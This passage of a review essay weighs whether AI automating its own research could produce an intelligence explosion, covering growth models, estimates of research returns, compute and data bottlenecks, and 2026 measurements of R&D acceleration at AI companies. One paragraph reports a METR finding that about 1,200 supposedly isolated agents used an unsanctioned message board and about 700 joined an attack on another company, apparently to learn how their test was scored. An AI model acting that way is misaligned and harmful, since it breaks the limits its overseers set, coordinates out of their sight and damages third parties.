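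Bostrom modeled how fast AI would improve as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so, and assumed that the difficulty would fall as AI became more intelligent. He based this assumption on the rapid improvement of computer chips, which he supposed had needed roughly constant effort. But the research effort behind each doubling of chip density rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

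Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds. Whether growth counts as explosive depends on the unit, and nobody has found a natural unit for intelligence. The lack of one is a problem for both Thorstad's fifth reason and the people he criticises.

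Thorstad's case is strong against an explosion that continues until machines are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. But the argument for barring civilian development requires only a much smaller one. Growth can be large without being unlimited, as with world population, which has grown fivefold since 1900. A burst that packed years of advances into months could do great harm even if progress then levelled off.

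Thorstad says that anyone who predicts existential catastrophe without runaway growth has to explain how a less powerful system would cause it, why people would not react in time, and why they should act now instead of leaving the problem to better-informed successors. He notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of ending humanity. MIRI predicts extinction, so it is fair to demand this explanation from it. But a government could reasonably restrict a technology that might kill tens of millions of people, so someone who supports a ban because of weapons only has to show that advanced AI might do so.

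### Claims that events have overtaken

El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) found that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement. It added that human researchers had supplied every major new design and that the leading models were still "narrow" statistical artefacts. That description is hard to defend now that unreleased models have found new weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. AI also plays a substantial part in building its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

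El Louadi's narrower claim still holds, because no AI system has yet designed and built its successor without people. Anthropic agrees but adds that this could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Proponents reply that sixty years without an explosion is weak evidence against one, since the theory predicts nothing unusual until AI can do most of the research. El Louadi also points out that annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach full marks.

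Kaplan made a stronger claim about goals the day after news of the Hugging Face break-in, writing that there was no reason to think a superintelligent AI would do anything but wait for instructions. By his account, OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced hacking, and it finished its task and reported the results. The evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Kaplan was right that they showed no wish to be free. But nobody had asked them to attack another company, and people who fear loss of control worry about that kind of unintended harm.

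Narayanan and Kapoor have tested their own view against newer systems. They and a team of collaborators gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both attempts. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026), an article in the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, spent less than half their budget for using AI models, and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of trying another approach.

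Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own methods. Still, the test measured judgement, which most benchmarks don't measure, so it is useful evidence that people still had an important role in research last summer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that agents already speed up work with a clear measure of success, such as making AI systems more efficient. This is a large exception, because more efficient systems let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips.

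Skeptics argue that the slow parts of research would still limit its overall pace. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule about computer programs, but the size of the effect depends on how large the slow parts are. If AI did half the work a hundred times faster and could not speed up the rest, research would go about twice as fast. If it could speed up 90% of the work by the same factor, research would go about nine times as fast, and a year's progress would take about six weeks.

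### Defences where harm occurs

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a shoe seller from a password thief, so training it to refuse would either block honest users or miss the thieves. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the theft whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would guard against biological weapons by restricting dangerous materials and equipment and screening orders for them, since these controls also work against people who do not use AI.

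Narayanan and Kapoor call their general approach resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it cannot predict. Much of it would help whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. Governments would hire more technical experts, require companies to report failures, protect whistleblowers and build early warning systems. Chan and colleagues want many of the same measures. Kaplan goes further and would have independent experts test and approve the most powerful systems, which is close to licensing.

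Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning export controls, licences to build powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models. They expect such rules to fail as training gets cheaper, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread. Even if the rules worked, much of the economy would depend on a few models, and one flaw could affect everyone, as when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need to study safety.

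El Louadi adds that talk of extinction helps the largest companies, which can present themselves as the only ones fit to handle AI while the public overlooks job losses, surveillance and their growing power. This is a reasonable objection to a licensing system that only large firms could afford, or to a government project that hired the current leaders. It is a much weaker objection to a universal ban, which would take away those companies' most valuable work.

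Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the expected-value calculations used to decide how long a delay is justified. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Proponents can answer that a government that declines to act is also relying on a guess that the risk is small.

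Resilience works poorly against harms that leave no chance to recover. Filters and screening improve because defenders learn from attacks, but nobody could learn from a system that had already taken control. Resilience also takes money and time, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Fixing a software flaw can take much longer than finding it, although Kaplan supposed that a model which finds thousands of flaws could fix them in not much more time. In November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, that a review of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws had counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 still with the software's maintainers.

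Open-weight models are the hardest case. Narayanan and Kapoor favour them because they spread power and let more people build defences, but they admit that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore recommend promoting these models cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would only affect new releases, however, because a government cannot undo earlier ones.

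## Whether AI research done by AI would keep accelerating

Thorstad wants strong evidence that AI would keep improving itself faster and faster through many rounds. Economists have looked for that evidence with a model in which AI systems do the research. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI adds more to the research effort than the next improvement requires.

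### The growth equation

Let *A* measure the quality of AI software. Most economists who use the model take quality to mean efficiency, so *A* doubles when the same chips can do twice as much work of the same standard. This avoids Kaplan's objection that intelligence is not one measurable thing. The simplest equation for a feedback loop is

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here dA/dt is the speed at which *A* rises, *k* is a constant, and the exponent *p* sets how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. Ord writes this exponent as *r*, but other researchers use that letter for something else.

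Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, k × A^(p − 1). If *p* is 1, the growth rate is constant and *A* grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If *p* is below 1, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, so progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is above 1, the growth rate rises with *A* and each doubling takes less time. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

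| *p* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3 years 4 months |
| 2 | Half as long | 2 years |

Whenever *p* is above 1, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With *p* at 1.5, *A* becomes infinite after about 41 months, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely good. He treats a singularity as a sign that some factor the equation leaves out must become dominant before that date.

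### Where the exponent comes from

Most of this work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones was explaining economic growth, so his *A* stood for technology, and he made progress depend on the number of researchers, *L*:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher, and λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The last parameter, β, measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate unless more researchers join.

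Technological growth slows if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially only because the population had grown exponentially too.

AI changes where researchers come from. Once AI systems can do all the research, the size of the workforce depends on the amount of compute, *C*, and on the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of *L* gives

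dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If the stock of chips stays fixed, this is the first equation with *p* = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, *p* is 1.3 and each doubling takes about 81% as long as the one before. If the values are swapped, *p* is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before.

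Ord points out that this is a model of an explosion in AI labour, since the researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. A company could also make its AI more intelligent, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are less sure whether leaving out intelligence makes the model's estimate too low or too high. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably change very little, and nobody knows how much extra research a cleverer system is worth.

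### Why each round takes time

These equations assume that researchers can use every small gain immediately. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the next round can begin. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and showed in August 2026 that a singularity depends on it far more than on the size of the gains.

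If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* never becomes infinite. It could still grow faster than any exponential. If each round squared *A*, for example, five rounds would take it from 2 to more than 4 billion.

A singularity needs generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to stay finite. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit. But if they take a year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years. Even adding the same small amount to *A* in each generation would then make *A* infinite.

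Yudkowsky's example of AI chip designers meets this condition. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a version of the example in 1985. Successive doublings of chip speed take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and so on, so the chips are 16 times as fast after 45 months and infinitely fast at 48.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to change their equipment. The first 45 months are unchanged. After that, speed doubles every three months, so the chips are 32 times as fast at 48 months and 512 times as fast at 60. There is no longer a singularity, but the chips are still about a thousand times as fast after 63 months.

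Ord thinks there is likely a minimum time needed to develop each generation of AI. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replace people in developing each generation, then settle into very fast exponential growth once that time cannot get any shorter. Progress would finally level off near a limit set by the chips, the algorithms or the data, which might be well short of the best intelligence that physics allows.

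This is a good reason to reject forecasts of infinite progress, but it offers little reassurance to people worried about speed. If AI research became ten times as fast and stayed at that pace, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

Ord's result also makes an explosion harder to recognise. Monthly growth could rise by ten percentage points every month for ever without *A* becoming infinite on any date. But someone who saw it rise from 10% to 20% and then 30%, and used only the first equation, would conclude that a singularity was coming. Observed speed-ups at AI companies are therefore evidence of acceleration but cannot show how far it will go.

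### How large the returns are

Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio *r* = λ/β, which Ho and Whitfill call the returns to research. If doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of the software, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, *r* is 2.

This ratio is above 1 exactly when Ord's exponent is above 1, so either number shows whether progress would accelerate. Forecasting how quickly it would accelerate requires the exponent, because the same ratio can go with different exponents. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3. With λ at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the ratio is still 2 but the exponent is only 1.1, so progress accelerates much more slowly.

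Ho and Whitfill estimated the ratio by comparing growth in research, measured by the number of published papers, with growth in efficiency, taken from earlier studies. Their central estimates for three fields run from about 1.2 to 1.9. For language models the estimate is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values below 1, so the data for those two fields are compatible with progress that fades.

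Counting papers misses ideas that come from elsewhere. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside companies, so including all of it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise *r*. Chan and colleagues describe a bias in the other direction. Compute grew enormously in the same years, and some software improvements helped only because training runs became larger, so *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

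Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate that does not depend on papers, using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency across the field roughly tripled each year. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort and staff the rest, these figures give a ratio of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

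Chan and colleagues used the averages from the three fields, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate that after full automation each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill accept that their data cannot determine λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio lengthens the 17 months only to about 23. A ratio below 1 would matter far more, because progress would then not keep accelerating.

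Most earlier estimates measure efficiency by the cost of training a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks instead at the cost of using a finished model, because that affects how many AI researchers a company can run. It relies mainly on the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a science exam, together with three estimates from training. By this measure, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If efficiency returns were 6% lower, the ratio would fall to 1.

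The four estimates behind this figure differ by a factor of more than ten. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained old designs with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but changes that help small and large models equally contributed only about 2.6-fold. If only those changes counted, *r* would be about 0.1. That is probably too low, because new ideas could still help at the very large scale that companies have already reached. But it shows the need for a measurement from a period when compute stayed constant.

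### Compute for experiments

The calculation so far assumes that ever more AI researchers could make progress with the same chips. But researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of compute: running these experiments, running the AI researchers, and training the next model. In a software explosion, the compute for all three has to come from a fixed stock.

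The size of the problem depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a company that is short of chips can compensate by designing better experiments or choosing them more carefully. If σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually achieve almost nothing without more compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when σ is below 1, progress could accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved. They find this implausible, since human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

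Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute can replace researchers, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Researchers' pay rose steeply relative to the price of compute in those years. The more a company responded by increasing its compute per researcher, the higher the implied σ. Their first calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which is well within the range that would allow an intelligence explosion.

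The second calculation allowed for the growing size of leading models. It assumed that only experiments close to that size are informative, so research depends on how many of them a company can afford, and each one has become much more expensive. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

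The data are too poor to decide between these results. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed, because they have in effect assumed that the number of large experiments stayed constant. The first result depends on how they calculated compute prices. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

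Some independent research gives reason to take the second calculation seriously. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) describes research which found, roughly, that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that AI might improve these predictions. Better predictions would help a great deal. More efficient algorithms would not help in the same way, because they let experiments need less compute but also raise the standard of the model that the experiments are meant to improve.

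In the borderline case, where σ is exactly 1, extra AI researchers still speed up progress, but by less. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort, so adding researchers without adding compute gives only a third of the usual returns. Their estimate of the returns for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and none of their central estimates stays above 1. The calculation that gives a tenfold speed-up in 17 months leaves compute out, so this is a serious objection to it.

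AI research could speed up a great deal before a shortage of compute stopped it from accelerating further. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a standard formula with a σ of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. Anyone who fears an explosion because it would leave governments no time to respond should find this almost as worrying as acceleration without limit.

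Experiments could settle much of the disagreement. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. They also want to know how often methods that work in small models still work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. But a full-scale test takes as much compute as a leading training run, so only a few companies could run one.

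### Data

More researchers and more chips may not help if a model has nothing new to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

Models avoid this problem in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check their attempts. A computer can also check much of AI research. An agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the new version learns faster. In biology, testing an idea may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

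An explosion might therefore be uneven. Ord warns that efficiency could keep rising while performance levels off on tasks whose results nobody can score automatically. AI might then become far better than people at programming while improving much more slowly at, say, diplomacy. This could still be dangerous, because a computer can check whether a hacking attempt has worked, so AI could keep getting better at hacking.

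Better data may also explain part of the progress that researchers usually credit to better algorithms. If so, past gains depended partly on people collecting that data, and are a poorer guide to what AI could achieve alone. Ho and Whitfill would think a software explosion less likely if data turned out to explain most of the gains, though they add that AI could filter and check data and build new practice problems.

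They propose controlled experiments to separate the effects of new algorithms from those of new data. A laboratory could train old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data, then compare the results. To test how much automatic scoring can improve a model, it could train one only on problems a computer can mark, then measure its improvement on all other tasks.

### Tasks that resist automation

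If people still have to do part of the research, that part eventually limits how fast the research can go. Skeptics make this point with Amdahl's law, but they treat the human part as fixed. If AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks, the limit keeps rising.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model how progress in one kind of research can speed up another. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips speed up software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research of every kind. In a simple simulation that automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth reaches a singularity within six years.

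The simulation starts from fully automated software research, which is what skeptics doubt. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain account of the same work, predicts explosive growth once AI does 13% of tasks, a threshold that sounds easier to reach. But this figure depends on very fast work on some tasks making up for slow work on the rest. If it can't, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and the acceleration can fade.

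Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli has tried to measure whether it is advancing that fast, using METR's tests. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model has a 50% success rate. This length, called the time horizon, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of short and long tasks in the tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

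Some of this progress came from larger training runs, so Tadepalli credits only 46% of it to software. Even with that adjustment, doubling the total research effort cuts the share of work that needs people by a factor of about 2.5. From this, Tadepalli calculates a second ratio, the returns on capability, which also has to exceed 1 for an explosion. The central estimate is 3.45, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

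An explosion in this model needs high returns on both efficiency and capability. If efficiency rose quickly but automation did not, a huge AI workforce would have to wait for a few people to finish their part. If only automation advanced quickly, a fixed AI workforce would have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli tried 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and both ratios were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to span very noisy evidence.

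A firmer finding is that efficiency, which had the lower returns in 80% of the combinations, is the more likely obstacle. Learning the true rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning all the other values together. AI companies could supply much of this information by publishing how much it costs them each year to get the same work from their models.

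The high estimate for automation is less certain than it looks. Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. But a system that can complete a day-long programming task might still be unable to choose which research question to pursue, even if an expert could do so in ten minutes. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely than it appears, and AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make one more likely.

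Better evidence exists but is not public. Anthropic has sorted its research work into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. If the company released the full list regularly, outsiders could see whether the same few tasks stayed hard to automate and how much of the staff's time those tasks took.

### Training runs and other waiting

Some parts of research take time however many researchers there are. A leading training run, for example, can last three months or more. According to Chan and colleagues, developers can get round this by improving an existing model with further training, or by using better algorithms to produce a model of the same quality in a shorter run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) also argues that better algorithms could keep shortening companies' training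 runs and experiments, because they have made both more efficient in the past.

However, a company can't get the full benefit of an efficiency gain in both speed and model quality. If training became eight times as efficient, a three-month run could shrink to about 11 days, or it could still take three months and produce a much better model. Shortening each round therefore reduces the improvement it produces. A company could split the gain between the two, but it would still give up some of the benefit assumed in the simple growth equation.

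Jones's equation also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in minutes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives a robot factory as a counterexample. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and then repeat the process. AI research has similar delays, because many computations cannot begin until earlier ones finish, and a million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating each other's work.

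Better tools for dividing and combining work would let more researchers contribute at once. If these tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecast of an explosion is unchanged. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology as a whole, Trammell expects a slower explosion. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

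AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones in one respect, since new copies start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and results. But they also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and Niels Bohr.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show when extra agents stop helping, and whether better tools change that point. Ord recommends that companies report their generation times, both for a model's main training and for the reinforcement learning that follows. If those times kept falling as AI did more of the work, they would still be some way above their minimum. If they stayed near three months,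 an explosion would have to come from larger gains in each generation.

### When the stock of chips grows too

All these estimates of a software explosion hold the stock of chips fixed, but companies are buying more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that total AI labour was growing more than 500 times as fast as human labour in early 2025, while the world's research effort was growing by less than 5% a year. Once AI labour rivals human labour, its growth alone could greatly speed up research, even if the returns on software were below 1.

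AI could also help make better chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would keep progress accelerating. It gives about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgements, and nobody has measured the underlying returns well enough to check them.

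The hardware loops are more promising by these odds, but they are much slower. Ord notes that designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. If a software explosion stalled for lack of compute, progress could speed up again as new chips arrived, but at first it would go no faster than people could build chip factories.

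## How far AI speeds up AI research today

AI does a large and growing share of the work at the leading AI companies, but that alone doesn't show how much faster AI is improving. A company could hand most of its programming to AI and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish. The figures that companies and outside researchers published in 2026 include measures of both how much work AI does and how fast the resulting models improve.

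### Why more code is not equally more research

AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share in January 2025, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic's engineers were also shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa explains why this increase doesn't imply that research went eight times as fast. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. It may also write a lot of low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

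Writing code is also only part of a researcher's job, and Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up one part. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes about 3.6 times as fast (1 / (0.2 + 0.08)). If AI did that 80% instantly, the whole job would go five times as fast.

AI would improve less than 3.6 times as fast, because researchers also need chips for experiments. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter about equally. In that model, making labour 3.6 times as fast makes the discovery of better methods only about 1.9 times as fast, the square root of 3.6. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute each year, and faster researchers don't change that. If better methods and extra compute had each supplied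 half of past progress, making most of the work ten times faster would make AI progress only about 1.45 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.9).

Asking staff how much AI helps them is not much more reliable than counting code. In the spring, Anthropic's staff reported that a model called Mythos made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated, with low confidence, that the model sped up their labour by a factor of about 1.55. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. In its own survey that month, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, since people may use AI to do extra tasks quickly that have little value.

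### How much research AI can do alone

In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and engineering work with people supervising it only at a high level, according to Chan and colleagues. By August, the share had reached 26%. If that 26% no longer took any human time and nothing else changed, staff would get through their work about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if supervising the AI takes a lot of time. The rise over five months is more striking than the 26% itself, although Anthropic rated its own work.

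*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents succeed at the research tasks its staff give them. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

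These differences matter because someone has to check the agent's work and redo it when it fails. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to do the whole task if the attempt fails. With a success rate of 46%, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours of human time, so the person works about 1.4 times as fast. With a success rate of 79%, the person works about 2.7 times as fast, and with 25%, less than 1.1 times as fast.

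The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give agents. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' improvement if researchers give them harder tasks as they improve, but overstates it if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which is a lot even compared with an AI researcher's salary. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, meanwhile called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

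### Choosing which experiments to run

If chips for experiments are scarce, an AI that chooses experiments well is more useful than one that only writes code quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from coding. The AI models and humans tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. The eight tasks included choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts, and each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

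Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, needing less than half the chip time to reach the same score. The 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably better than the experts, but the margin is uncertain. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

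Recent models have become much quicker at finding a good solution. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no similar acceleration. Greater efficiency would help a company short of chips a great deal, but better results matter more if progress depends on solutions that nobody has found yet.

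The experiment also made research easier than usual by giving everyone a well-defined problem and a fast, reliable score. Nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant and the experts had worked with the score visible. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment.

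None of 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result isn't clear evidence of a limit on AI. Adapting known methods was probably the sensible strategy for everyone, given 40 hours on one chip. Only a longer test could show whether AI can invent something as important as the methods behind today's models.

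### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, because the evidence is inside the companies. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR staff examine its evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff that interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

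METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks that a computer or an AI model can grade. The main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models had gained about as much in the past year as in the two years before.

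Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. At 1.3 times the old rate, a year's progress takes about nine months, and at 3 times it takes four months.

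METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said publishing it could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it described what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.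 It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not have persuaded every reader.

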